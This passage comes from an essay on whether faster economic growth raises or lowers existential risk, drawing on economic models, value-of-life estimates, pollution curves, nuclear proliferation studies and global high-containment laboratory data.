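Some of the most important safeguards seem to lie between these cases. A government can write one rule for all AI developers, but its staff must still examine each new system, and if systems arrive twice as fast, the staff have half as long to examine each one.

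### Stopping and slowing down

If all the danger comes from inventing, stopping for good is always the safest course, because the hazard is zero when Ȧ is zero. Going slowly may be much less safe than stopping, because a slow society still makes every dangerous invention eventually.

Suppose ten inventions lie ahead, and each carries a hazard of 0.01 at today's pace. The chance of catastrophe is then 9.5 percent, or 4.9 percent if society stops after five. If society instead makes all ten at a tenth of the pace, the chance stays at 9.5 percent when ζ is 1, falls to 1 percent when ζ is 2, and rises to 27 percent when ζ is 0.5. In that last case, slowing down is worse than continuing at today's pace, though stopping after five is better than either.

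Jones's stopping rule also depends on a society being safe once it has stopped, but existing arsenals and laboratories carry some danger every year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the case for complete stagnation is "knife-edge" in their more general model, meaning that it holds only if the exponents have exactly the right values. Real proposals rarely call for complete stagnation. According to Semafor's *View*, the AI Futures Project proposed in 2026 that the United States and China pause frontier AI research together for a couple of years, and its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that the group are "not exactly de-growthers".

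In a model with ζ = 1 and nothing else, such a pause would only postpone the danger. It helps if people use the time to make the next step safer (lowering δ̄ in the formula), and under the plan the pause is meant for building safeguards. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a summary of Jones's paper for non-economists, adds decisions about pausing to his model. Its author found in 2025 that a coding error had hidden some of the best solutions. In the corrected version, a pause is worthwhile in some cases.

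### Learning before adopting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, studied how quickly a society should adopt a new technology across many sectors of the economy when it can learn about the dangers over time. In their model, the best course is to adopt the technology gradually, usually at an increasing pace.

A hypothetical example shows why caution can be worthwhile. Ten industries could each gain 1 unit a year for 20 years from a technology, but there is a 10 percent chance that it is harmful and each industry that adopts it loses 50 units instead. If all ten adopt it at once, the expected gain is 130. If one industry tries it for a year and this reveals whether it is harmful, the others can adopt it only if it is safe. The expected gain is then about 167, even though the other nine industries miss a year of gains if the technology is safe.

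Acemoglu and Lensman also found that if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, society should adopt the technology more slowly when its productivity grows faster. One reason for this result, which they call paradoxical, is that when productivity rises quickly, most of the benefit comes in later years. Waiting a year therefore gives up a smaller share of the total benefit, while the damage from a mistake keeps growing. Firms that don't bear all of this damage have too little reason to wait, so there is a role for regulation in the model.

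Their argument concerns how widely people use a technology, not whether anyone invents it, and it requires a trial that society can survive. A cautious trial would reveal that an AI system gives bad medical advice, but it would not help with a black ball that destroys civilisation the first time anyone uses it. Where small failures do give warning, learning is a reason to expect ζ to be above 1, because running ten experiments in a row gives people nine chances to apply what they learned from earlier ones, and running all ten at once gives them none.

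### How to find out what ζ is

Nobody has measured ζ, and nobody could infer it from the long record of growth. When technology grows at a steady percentage rate, the amount it grows each year is proportional to its level, so the hazard depends on A^(α+ζ). A historian who could observe the hazard rate would therefore learn only the sum of α and ζ. They couldn't tell whether the hazard rose because later inventions were more dangerous or because the world was inventing more at once.

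Evidence about ζ has to come from periods when the pace of work changed but its nature did not. If a field doubles its number of experiments in a year and its accidents double too, ζ is about 1. If accidents rise by 41 percent, ζ is about 0.5, and if they quadruple it is about 2. In general,

ζ = ln(ratio of accidents per year) / ln(ratio of experiments per year).

For example, if a group of virology laboratories increased from 100 to 200 comparable experiments a year and its serious accidents rose from 4 to 11, the formula would give about 1.5. With so few accidents, chance could explain much of the difference. The laboratories might also have spent more on safety or reported accidents more honestly as they grew, and either change would distort the result.

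Investigators could also look at the causes directly. They would have evidence for a high ζ if inspectors spent less time on each project during a boom, if developers released new AI systems before outsiders had finished testing the old ones, or if an accident in one laboratory made accidents elsewhere more likely. They would have evidence for a low ζ if many projects repeated the same risky step, so that doing them together added little danger. But these observations concern accidents that people survive. Even if a field's small accidents are independent, several projects could still fail together in a rare disaster, and ζ for that disaster might be much higher.

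## Whether richer societies become safer

The models that favour growth most strongly assume that people give up a larger share of their consumption for safety as they get richer. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, humanity has a chance of long-term survival only if γ, the curvature of utility, is above 1. Otherwise, even an ideal planner shifts consumption to safety too slowly. Economists can test whether people's preferences meet this condition by looking at the pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs and the amounts that countries spend on health.

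### What the condition implies about the value of life

Economists measure the demand for safety with the value of a statistical life (VSL), the price people put on a small change in their risk of dying, scaled up to one expected death. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $960 a year for a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying at work. On average one of them dies each year, and together they receive $9.6 million, which is the VSL. The income elasticity of the VSL is the percentage by which it rises when income rises by 1 percent.

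Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, showed how this elasticity depends on γ. They write the well-being that a person gets from a year of life as

u(c) = b + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

where c is consumption and b is a constant that reflects how much better it is to be alive than dead. Dividing by the well-being that one more dollar brings, which is c^(−γ), turns this into money:

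value of a year of life = b × c^γ − c / (γ − 1).

If γ is above 1 and consumption is high, the first term is much larger than the second, so the value of a year of life grows roughly as c^γ. With γ at 1.5, someone whose already high consumption quadruples values a year of life about eight times as highly in dollars, or about twice as highly in years of consumption.

At ordinary incomes the elasticity is higher than γ. The same equation gives

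elasticity = γ + 1/R,

where R is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation γ is 1.5 and R is about 4 today, so the elasticity should be 1.75. If γ is exactly 1 and R is 5, the elasticity is 1.2. An elasticity slightly above 1 is therefore not enough to satisfy the survival condition at present incomes. The formula also assumes that people don't live longer as they get richer. If they do, they have more years to protect, and the VSL has to rise even faster to imply the same γ.

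How fast the planner's hazard rate falls depends on how far γ is above 1. With the simulation's other values, the rate eventually halves about every 170 years if γ is 1.5, but only about every 730 years if γ is 1.1. If the hazard rate started at 0.2 percent a year and fell at these speeds, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 61 percent with γ at 1.5 and 12 percent with γ at 1.1.

### What wages and surveys show

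*Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) collects 953 estimates from 68 studies of how much more employers pay for dangerous work, and corrects for journals' tendency to leave out estimates that look too low. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) instead uses surveys that ask people what they would pay to be safer. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* has the largest recent comparison, with 3,870 estimates from 49 countries, and covers both kinds of evidence.

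| Analysis | People compared | Income elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Viscusi and Masterman, wages | Within the United States | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Viscusi and Masterman, wages | Other countries | About 1.1 |
| Masterman and Viscusi, surveys | Richer countries | About 0.55 |
| Masterman and Viscusi, surveys | Poorer countries | About 1.0 |
| OECD, both methods | All countries | 1.0 to 1.1 |

None of these figures reaches 1.2. If R is 5, an elasticity of 1.1 implies a γ of 0.9, and an elasticity of 0.55 implies a γ of only 0.35. Taken at face value, these figures imply that even an ideal planner would let the hazard rate settle above zero, making a catastrophe eventually certain.

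The pattern across incomes also fits the theory poorly. In Viscusi and Masterman's data, the elasticity is 2.58 among the lowest values of life and 0.35 among the highest. The theory predicts some decline, because R rises with income and 1/R shrinks, but the elasticity should level off at γ. If γ is above 1, the elasticity should never fall below 1. The decline may have causes other than income. When Viscusi and Masterman let the elasticity vary directly with income, they found no significant effect, and only two of the thirteen foreign countries in their sample, India and Pakistan, were not high-income economies.

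A better reason to doubt the pessimistic reading is that most of these studies compare richer and poorer people at roughly the same time, whereas the model describes one society growing richer over generations. Few studies follow a population over time, and their results vary widely. According to the OECD's review, the economists Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn found an implied elasticity of 1.5 to 2.0 in American wages between 1940 and 1980. Two surveys in China, eleven years apart, implied an elasticity of 3, and two in the Czech Republic, five years apart, implied about 0.77. Wages in Taiwan gave 2 to 5 at first, but only 0.65 to 0.91 once the researchers accounted for workers choosing their own combination of pay and danger.

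Such studies usually attribute the whole change in what people will pay for safety to income. If people came to care more about safety for other reasons, such as better information about risks, the studies overstate the effect of income. When the OECD used only changes within countries, its estimate of this effect was above 1, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from about −1.5 to 4.8, so the result is compatible with almost any view.

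Macroeconomists estimate figures like 1.5 from choices that have little to do with death, such as how much people save when interest rates change. Those choices suggest that extra consumption loses value quickly. The wage studies suggest that it loses value slowly, or that people don't trade money against danger as they do in the model. For example, a worker may not know how dangerous a job is and may have few other jobs to choose from.

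The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* advises governments to use an elasticity of 1, and to check their results with 0.5 for rich countries and 1.5 for others. With an elasticity of 1, people who become twice as rich pay twice as much for the same reduction in risk, which is the same share of their income as before. A government that followed this advice would spend more on safety as its country grew richer, but it would not spend the growing share of income on which the existential risk Kuznets curve depends.

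### What countries spend on health

Health spending is more encouraging. Hall and Jones report that health care made up 5.2 percent of total spending in the United States in 1950, 9.4 percent in 1975 and 15.4 percent in 2000. Life expectancy rose from 68.2 to 76.9 years over the same half-century. They argue that people with a γ above 1 would choose to spend a rising share on health, because a third car adds little for someone who already has two, while an extra year of life gives them another year to enjoy everything else. In their projections, the best share to spend on health usually passes 30 percent by the middle of this century.

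In their simplest model, the ratio of health spending to other spending should equal R multiplied by the percentage by which health improves when health spending rises by 1 percent. The ratio rose about 3.3-fold between 1950 and 2000, from 0.055 to 0.182. If that percentage stayed constant and consumption grew by 2 percent a year, the value of a year of life must have risen with an elasticity of about 2.2. This is close to the top of Costa and Kahn's range and far above the wage estimates from within the United States.

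The calculation assumes that Americans spent what was best for them, which critics of American health care would dispute. Insurance can lead patients to use treatments that cost more than they are worth, and new treatments raise spending by giving people more to buy. Hall and Jones reply that the health share has risen in virtually every advanced country, although those countries pay for care in very different ways. They add that a society doesn't have to use an expensive treatment just because it exists, and that the decision to invent it also reflects what people value.

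Research has also shifted toward health. In a summary published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER 2013), Jones reported that health accounted for about 7 percent of American research and development in 1960 and more than 25 percent in 2006. Medical equipment and drugs accounted for 4 percent of patents in 1963 and more than 13 percent in 1999. This fits the argument of *Life and Growth* that a rich society comes to value safety over further consumption. It also shows that the direction of research can change a great deal within two generations.

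Medicine is easier to sell than protection against rare disasters. A patient who pays for heart surgery gets the benefit, and a government that pays for it can point to the people who survived. Disaster protection covers everyone whether or not they pay, and if it works, nobody can tell who would have died without it. People who become richer may therefore spend heavily on their own survival and still neglect dangers they share with the rest of the world.

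### Pollution that crosses borders

Pollution is an example of a shared danger. In 1998, the economist Nancy Stokey built a model in which environmental damage first rises with income and then falls, a pattern economists call an environmental Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner based their hazard function closely on her model.

The best-known early evidence comes from Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger, who in the 1990s compared measurements of air and river pollution from many countries. They found that, for most pollutants, growth increased pollution in poor countries and reduced it in richer ones. The fall in American sulphur dioxide emissions that Karnofsky cited fits this pattern. Grossman and Krueger did not think the improvement was automatic, and thought stricter environmental rules were the most likely explanation.

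Carbon dioxide behaved differently. Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Thomas Selden found in the same decade that emissions per person rose more slowly at high incomes but kept rising across the range of incomes that countries had then reached. Several rich countries have cut their emissions since, so emissions may eventually fall as incomes rise. But carbon dioxide remains in the atmosphere for so long that its concentration keeps rising for decades after emissions peak.

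This difference is roughly what we would expect from the incentives. Suppose a country with 4 percent of the world's people can spend $1 to prevent $10 of damage. If the damage is from smoke over its own cities, its citizens get the full $10 benefit. If it is from climate change, they get about 40 cents, and many of the people who benefit most haven't been born yet. So a country that acts sensibly for its own citizens will reduce the smoke but not its carbon emissions.

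Like carbon dioxide emissions, existential risks threaten people everywhere as well as later generations, who would never live if a catastrophe happened. They are also harder to learn from than local pollution. People in industrial cities could see and smell the smoke for decades before they acted, and the air recovered when they did. A society that waits for similar evidence about an engineered pandemic may get it too late. The curves for local pollutants are therefore good evidence that wealth leads people to deal with visible, local dangers, but weak evidence that it leads them to deal with existential risks.

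Most of the curves come from comparing rich and poor countries, and a poor country today may not follow the path that rich ones took. Some rich countries have cleaner air partly because they import goods from factories elsewhere, which the world as a whole can't do.

### What governments spend on preventing catastrophes

There is little direct evidence on spending against existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million on it in 2020. They think the true sacrifice is much larger, because his figure leaves out the consumption people forgo when governments regulate dangerous activities, as well as measures against smaller disasters that also help against the largest ones. They add that the share of resources going to existential safety has only ever increased. Three hundred years ago it was apparently zero, since hardly anyone had thought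 that humanity might destroy itself. The increase could mean that wealth leads to safety, but it fits equally well with people starting to spend once they had built the atomic bomb and understood what it could do.

Shulman and Thornley argue that present spending on reducing existential risk is far too low, even by the cost-benefit standards that governments already apply to roads and factories. Their case rests on an estimate that $400 billion of well-chosen spending would lower a decade's existential risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, and it doesn't require any special concern for future generations.

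In a country of 330 million people such as the United States, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points prevents 330,000 deaths on average, at a cost of about $1.2 million per life saved. American agencies were already willing to pay far more than that a decade ago. Viscusi and Masterman list values of $9.4 million at the Department of Transportation and $9.7 million at the Environmental Protection Agency. At $9.6 million per life, the programme would be worth about $3.2 trillion, or eight times its cost, even without counting foreigners or people not yet born.

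The estimate that the programme would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points is weak, because it is a judgement about programmes that nobody has tried on this scale. But the programme would still pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 8,000 instead of 1 in 1,000.

A small country of 10 million that paid the whole bill would save 10,000 of its own citizens on average, at $40 million each, which is more than any government would pay. It would do better to wait for a large country to act. Carbon dioxide emissions pose the same difficulty, but here the stakes are high enough for the largest countries to gain from acting alone.

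Shulman and Thornley's case creates a problem for the view that growth will bring safety. Their programme would cost $1.2 million per life saved, which is about the average value of a statistical life that Viscusi and Masterman calculate for upper-middle-income countries. By their method, a country reaches that value at an income of about $7,000 a person, an eighth of American income in 2015. If the United States has long been rich enough to want this programme and still hasn't bought it, something other than a lack of wealth must be holding it back. Voters may not notice disasters that don't happen, and officials get little credit for preventing them. Further growth might raise the programme's return from eightfold to sixteenfold, but there is no obvious reason why that would persuade a government that has ignored the existing return.

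Growth could still help less directly. A richer government can more easily absorb a mistake, and a richer country has more universities and foundations where someone may take up a neglected problem. These effects are real but much less dependable than the planner's policy, which responds to every increase in wealth.

### Wisdom per unit of GDP

Wealth might also make people safer by improving their judgement. This leaves open whether the world gains more wisdom per unit of GDP from slow or fast growth, a question Tomasik raised in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk.

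Tomasik asks the reader to imagine that people in the Middle Ages had developed technology so quickly that they came close to building general AI, a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but he thinks not enough to match the wisdom people actually gained over the following centuries, so they would have made worse decisions with the same machines. He compares growth to the formation of crystals, which have fewer defects when they grow slowly.

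A simple formula shows what the disagreement is about. Suppose that a dangerous technology arrives when the world economy is four times its present size, and let

wisdom gained by then = a × years + b × doublings of GDP.

Here b is the wisdom that comes with wealth, and a is the wisdom that comes with time alone, as people argue, settle quarrels and get used to what they have already invented. The technology arrives once the economy has doubled twice, which takes 35 years at 4 percent growth and 139 years at 1 percent. Since both worlds have had the same two doublings by then, b makes no difference to the comparison, and evidence that rich countries are more peaceful, tolerant or democratic doesn't settle which world is wiser when the technology arrives. The slow world is wiser if a is above zero and less wise if a is below zero.

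The medieval example is weaker evidence that a is positive than it seems. Printing, modern science and the Industrial Revolution came after the Middle Ages, so much of the wisdom people have gained since then came with technology and wealth and belongs to b. If the medieval economy had stayed the same for 600 years, its people might not have become much wiser. The example also compresses centuries of invention into a short period, whereas any real policy would change the growth rate by a percentage point or two. Still, it is hard to believe that time contributed nothing. Some lessons, such as how to live beside a rival with nuclear weapons, seem to have required years of experience that greater wealth could not have replaced.

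Tomasik also gives reasons to think that a could be negative. He writes that conditions are fairly good now and that a long wait might include another cold war. He also heard from a friend that the investor Peter Thiel considers growth important for cooperation. In a growing economy one group can gain without another losing, while in a stagnant one people fight over shares of a fixed total.

The economist Benjamin Friedman made the fullest case for this view in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005). He argued that people judge their standard of living partly against their own past and partly against their neighbours. When most people are better off than they used to be, they worry less about who is ahead of them and become more willing to accept immigrants, help the poor and support democracy. When incomes stop rising, they have only their neighbours to compare themselves with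 and become less generous. His evidence comes mainly from the histories of the United States, Britain, France and Germany. He acknowledged that the United States in the 1930s was an exception, since the Depression led to the New Deal's reforms instead of a retreat from democracy.

Friedman's argument is about the rate of growth, so it addresses Tomasik's question in a way that evidence about rich countries does not. In the formula, *a* would then depend on how fast incomes rise. If time adds 1 unit of wisdom a decade at 4 percent growth and removes half a unit a decade at 1 percent, the fast world gains 3.5 units before the danger arrives and the slow world loses 7. But Friedman's cases mostly contrast rising incomes with stagnant or falling ones, so they are little evidence of whether a society whose incomes already rise by 2 percent a year would become more tolerant at 4 percent. They also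 concern the incomes of ordinary families, and a boom whose gains went to a few company owners might not have the same effect.

### Democracy

Rich countries are more likely to be democracies, and political scientists long took this as a sign that growth leads to democracy. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, James Robinson and Pierre Yared tested the idea in *Income and Democracy* (2008). They compared each country with its own past, rather than with other countries, to see whether it became more democratic after it became richer. This removes the influence of anything permanent about a country, such as its geography or colonial history.

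The relationship between income and democracy disappeared. Countries whose incomes rose faster than others' in the later twentieth century did not become more democratic as a result. The four economists also looked at income changes from outside a country's politics, such as growth among its trading partners, and again found no effect on democracy. They suggested that events long ago had set some countries on a path to both wealth and democracy and others on a path to neither.

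Other economists soon challenged the result on statistical grounds. Jess Benhabib, Alejandro Corvalan and Mark Spiegel pointed out that many countries already have the highest possible democracy score, so further growth can't raise it. When they allowed for this, they found that income had a positive effect on democracy, even within countries. Benedikt Heid, Julian Langer and Mario Larch also found a positive effect with a method designed for institutions that change slowly. The link therefore remains, but it is weaker than it appears in a simple comparison of rich and poor countries, and the estimated effect depends on the method.

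All these studies test whether a higher level of income leads to more democracy. They treat growth as the way a country reaches that level, and none tests whether reaching the same level faster would make it more democratic.

### Trade and war

Growth usually brings more trade, and countries that trade with each other have more to lose from war. In *Make Trade Not War?* (2008), Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig studied military conflicts between pairs of countries in the second half of the twentieth century. They found that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded a lot with each other, but more likely to fight if they traded a lot with the rest of the world, because each could then replace the other's goods more easily. General growth in trade may therefore make some wars less likely and others more likely. Even important trading partners sometimes fight, as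 Britain and Germany did in 1914.

This evidence is about how much countries trade, which depends on their wealth and policies. The clearest evidence about the rate of growth concerns civil wars. In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2004), Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti studied African countries where most people depended on farming. Poor rainfall reduced growth for reasons unrelated to politics, and civil conflict became considerably more likely afterwards. Antonio Ciccone later disputed the finding, arguing that it depended on measuring year-to-year changes in rainfall instead of the amount that fell.

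Even if the finding holds, a sudden loss of income in a poor farming country is very different from slightly slower growth in a rich one, and a civil war is very different from a war between nuclear powers. There have been too few wars between nuclear powers for statistics to be of much use, and there are arguments on both sides. Slower growth might lead to conflict, which could speed up dangerous research, as in Kawoomba's example of a cold war. But Tomasik's essay cites the arms-control expert Steven Pifer, who suggested that economic trouble might make Russia more willing to disarm because it would struggle to pay for its weapons.

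## How growth in poorer countries shifts the balance

Growth in poor countries is mostly catch-up growth, which produces few inventions, but it could still affect existential risk. Tomasik, in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, saw effects in both directions and called the overall effect unclear. More development could let more countries compete in technological arms races, which would make it harder to coordinate restraint. It could also bring more democracy and peace, and make countries more likely to join institutions for global governance.

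Growth has other effects that Tomasik did not discuss in detail. Growing countries build laboratories that handle dangerous germs. They train scientists, some of whom work on frontier technology, and they give companies elsewhere more customers for new products. They also get better at detecting new diseases and have more people who could work on protection. The contribution to research is the easiest of these effects to quantify.

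### How much poorer countries add to world research

High-income countries account for about 65 percent of the world's research spending, China for about 27 percent, India for about 3 percent and other middle-income countries for about 5 percent. Low-income countries, where roughly 700 million people live, account for about 0.2 percent. These are rounded figures based on national statistics that UNESCO and the OECD collect. Counts of scientific papers show a similar gap. The US National Science Board attributed 27 percent of the papers published in 2022 to China, 14 percent to the United States and 6 percent to India. Low-income countries together produced well under 1 percent.

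These shares allow a rough calculation. One extra percentage point of growth a year for ten years leaves an economy about 10 percent larger than it would have been. Suppose that its research spending also ends up 10 percent higher, and that inventors everywhere respond to the larger market, so that world research rises by the same percentage as world demand. Low-income countries account for about 0.5 percent of world output at market prices, India for 3.5 percent and China for 17 percent.

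| Where the extra growth happens | Rise in world research from the countries' own spending | Rise including the larger market | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income countries | 0.02% | 0.07% | About a week |
| India | 0.3% | 0.65% | About two months |
| China | 2.7% | 4.4% | About 13 months |

The last column shows how much sooner the world would reach a given level of research effort, assuming that effort normally grows by 4 percent a year. The date of any single invention would move by less, because the extra effort builds up gradually over the decade and researchers partly duplicate each other's work.

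The inputs are rough, but the result for the poorest countries hardly depends on them. Doubling their share of world research would add only about two days. The assumption about markets is probably too generous, since people on very low incomes spend most of any gain on food, housing and goods that already exist. But countries often spend a larger share of income on research as they grow richer. China's research spending has risen from less than 1 percent of output in 2000 to more than 2.5 percent now. If research in the poorest countries grew twice as fast as their economies, it would still add only about 0.04 percent to the world total.

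Over a decade or two, then, growth in the poorest countries has little effect on when either dangerous or protective inventions arrive, so it does little to support the growth optimists' case. Growth in India matters more, and China is already at the research frontier. MacroPolo, an American think tank, looked at the researchers behind the papers accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 47 percent of the top fifth had taken their first degree in China. Changes in Chinese growth affect frontier research, and the models in earlier sections apply to them directly.

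A country's current share of research is a poor guide to its effect on technology over fifty years. China was among the world's poorest countries in 1980, and a forecast based on its share of research at that time would have been badly wrong. Faster growth in Ethiopia or the Democratic Republic of Congo might have a comparable effect in the second half of this century. Birth rates tend to fall as countries develop, so faster growth may also mean fewer people in the long run, which would offset some of the increase in scientists. These long-run effects matter if the decisive dangers are a century away, but can be ignored if they will come within twenty years.

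### More countries that could build the bomb

A country can copy a dangerous technology without inventing anything new itself. Tomasik's example was nuclear weapons. He thought that many African countries were probably too poor to pursue them, while slightly richer countries such as India, Pakistan and Iran could. He also quoted a prediction by David Jeremiah, an American admiral, that conventional weapons would spread as more nations gained the wealth to use advanced technology.

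An agreement not to build a weapon becomes more fragile with each additional country that could build it. Suppose each such country has a 95 percent chance of keeping its promise, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep it is 86 percent with three countries, 60 percent with ten and 36 percent with twenty. The effect of growth therefore depends on how many countries would want the weapon if poverty did not hold them back.

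Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, built a data set that divides the path to a nuclear weapon into three stages, and used statistical models to estimate how likely a country is to move to the next stage in a given year. They found that proliferation was strongly linked to the level of economic development. It was also linked to outside threats, the lack of a great power's protection and low integration in the world economy. In this model, growth can therefore make proliferation more or less likely. A country that grows through exports can better afford a weapon, but it also has more trade to lose if others impose sanctions.

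Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007) used data from 1939 to 1992 to study separately which countries started weapons programmes and which had weapons. They found that security concerns and technological capability helped to explain which countries started programmes. Economic capability did more to explain which countries ended up with weapons than which started programmes.

Way and Weeks (2012), in *Making it Personal*, extended the analysis to 1946–2009 and ran it with both teams' lists of programme dates. They focused mainly on personalist dictatorships, in which one leader controls the army, the ruling party and appointments to high office. These regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4 percent of their years on Jo and Gartzke's dates and 7 percent on an updated version of Singh and Way's. For all other governments the figures were 2.7 and 2.1 percent. Income per person had no significant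 effect. When Way and Weeks left out every country with an economy smaller than the smallest that had ever begun a programme, personalist regimes still had about five times the odds of other regimes.

Wealth may still matter. The model also included an index of each country's material and military resources, and countries with more of them were more likely to pursue the bomb. Growth increases these resources, so the index may capture some of its effect. Because economic data were missing, Way and Weeks also dropped the years after 2000 from these versions of the model, which therefore exclude Libya's decision to give up its programme and North Korea's first test.

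Income might also appear to have no effect because its effect reverses as countries get richer. Suppose that a country's yearly chance of starting a programme is 0.1 percent at an income of $1,000 a person, 0.5 percent at $5,000 and 0.1 percent at $25,000. A model like Way and Weeks's, which fits a single straight line to the logarithm of income, would find no effect, although growth from $1,000 to $5,000 would make a country five times as likely to start. Some cases fit such a curve. Switzerland seriously considered nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s and Sweden went further, but both stopped and went on growing. Japan and West Germany were rich enough to build a bomb and never did, but both had American protection, so it is hard to attribute their restraint to wealth. The statistical record does not settle whether the danger falls again at high incomes.

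It may not settle much else. *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2015) tested 31 variables that earlier studies had considered important. Only a minority explained past proliferation well, and even fewer helped to predict it. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* gives two of the reasons. Few countries have built a nuclear weapon, and governments keep their programmes secret, so a new document about one or two countries can change a study's conclusion. In Way and Weeks's two lists, for example, Singh and Way count Egypt and Libya as having pursued the bomb and Sweden and Yugoslavia as having fallen short of that, while Jo and Gartzke do the opposite.

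Individual cases are more informative about whether poverty prevents a programme. Arms Control Wonk (2017) argued that the total size of an economy matters more than income per person, because it determines how much a government can draw on. The site compared nuclear states' economies in the year of their first test or device, in 1990 dollars. Israel's was worth about $17 billion in 1967 and North Korea's about $25 billion in 2006, against $139 billion for Pakistan in 1998 and $500 billion for India in 1974. A country of 60 million people with an income of $500 each would have a larger economy than North Korea had in 2006.

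By that standard Ethiopia passed the threshold long ago, and it is not known to have sought a bomb. North Korea, which the World Bank still classes as a low-income country, built one. The same weapon takes up a much larger share of a small economy, but poverty doesn't seem to be what stops most poor countries. *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation* (Meyer, 1984), an early statistical study, similarly found that political and military motives explained countries' decisions better than technical ability did. Further growth in the poorest countries would probably add few nuclear states, and most of the danger would come from the few that have both a serious enemy and no powerful ally.

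Growing countries also want electricity, and nuclear power brings some of the skills and materials that a bomb requires. According to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), such programmes raise a country's technical capacity, but their political effects limit the spread of weapons. A country with civilian reactors attracts more outside attention, which makes a weapons programme harder to hide, and it has more to lose from sanctions if foreign suppliers withdraw. But Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) report a finding by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow that technical help from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which exists partly to prevent proliferation, makes it more likely. Membership of global institutions, which Tomasik counted as a benefit of development, can therefore also increase the risk of proliferation.

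Nuclear weapons may be a poor guide to later technologies because they need rare materials and large plants that inspectors can look for. Training a leading AI system costs so much that most rich countries have no company able to do it, so growth in poor countries is unlikely to add competitors at the frontier soon. Engineering a virus is far cheaper, so the danger may depend more on how many people, in any country, have the training than on how many states have the money.

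### Where the high-risk laboratories are

Laboratories at biosafety level 4 (BSL-4) study lethal, contagious germs for which there are few or no effective treatments, such as the Ebola virus. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* found 69 of them in operation, under construction or planned in 27 countries, up from 59 in 23 countries two years earlier. Of the 51 in operation, 36 were in Europe and North America, but 11 of the 15 planned laboratories were in Asia. Middle-income countries accounted for eight of the 15. India, which already had two, was planning four more, and China, Kazakhstan, the Philippines and Brazil were planning one each.

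The report also scored each country's laws and regulations on biosafety (preventing accidents), biosecurity (preventing theft and deliberate misuse), and oversight of dual-use research, which is done for good purposes but could help someone cause harm. A separate score measured participation in treaties and international groups. The averages below group the 27 countries by the World Bank's 2023 income classes.

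| Income class | Countries | Biosafety (of 20) | Biosecurity (of 18) | Dual-use research (of 10) | Overall (of 48) | International engagement (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 17 | 16.5 | 12.6 | 2.4 | 31.5 | 11.1 |
| Upper-middle | 7 | 14.3 | 9.0 | 0.4 | 23.7 | 7.1 |
| Lower-middle | 3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 9.0 | 8.0 |

The table has no row for low-income countries because none of them had or planned such a laboratory. The danger from new facilities arises in middle-income countries, which can afford to build a laboratory before they have written the rules to govern it. India and the Philippines each scored 11 out of 48 overall, and Côte d'Ivoire, which was building its first laboratory, scored 5. China scored 33, more than Germany or Switzerland, which is another reason not to treat it like India.

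The averages are consistent with a Kuznets curve, but three lower-middle-income countries are far too few to establish one, and the exceptions are large. Saudi Arabia is rich and scored 3, the lowest of all. Kazakhstan scored 30, six points above Switzerland. Income also seems to make little difference to scores on dual-use research, which matters most for an engineered pandemic. Canada scored 9 out of 10 there, and no other country scored more than 5. Singapore, Spain, China and Russia scored zero. Only two of the 27 countries had rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Growth apparently hasn't solved this part of the problem even in rich countries.

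The scores count laws but don't measure whether laboratories obey them. They also omit voluntary guidelines and any local rules stricter than the national ones. Gregory Koblentz, a co-author of the report, said in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Research with exotic viruses risks a deadly outbreak, scientists warn* (2023) that in some cases countries had built laboratories without local regulations or meaningful oversight. Outsiders can't easily make up for a weak national regulator. CSET's *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications* notes that no international body monitors or regulates research in high-containment laboratories, and that the World Health Organization only issues guidance.

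BSL-4 laboratories also provide protection. Of the 66 whose owners King's College London could identify, 41 were government public-health institutions, whose work can include diagnosing suspected infections and developing vaccines. Only 13 were mainly for defence. Growth made the laboratories affordable, but fear of disease determined when governments paid for them. Construction sped up after the anthrax letters of 2001 and the SARS outbreak of 2003, and nine countries announced 12 new laboratories after Covid-19 began.

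Some of the riskiest experiments take place one level down, in BSL-3+ laboratories. These are high-containment laboratories with extra precautions that no international guidance defines. Scientists have used them to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus and to make germs that could cause a pandemic more virulent or more transmissible. The report lists 57 of these laboratories, including 40 in Europe and North America, ten in Asia and two in Africa. If the worst laboratory accident comes from an experiment that makes a virus more dangerous, it is still more likely to begin in a rich country, despite rich countries' better scores.

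### Noticing and stopping outbreaks

These dangers have to be weighed against the protection that better health systems provide, including earlier detection of epidemics. If cases double every week, an outbreak detected four weeks earlier is one-sixteenth the size when the response begins. The Ebola epidemic that eventually killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa spread in Guinea for about three months before anyone identified the virus in March 2014.

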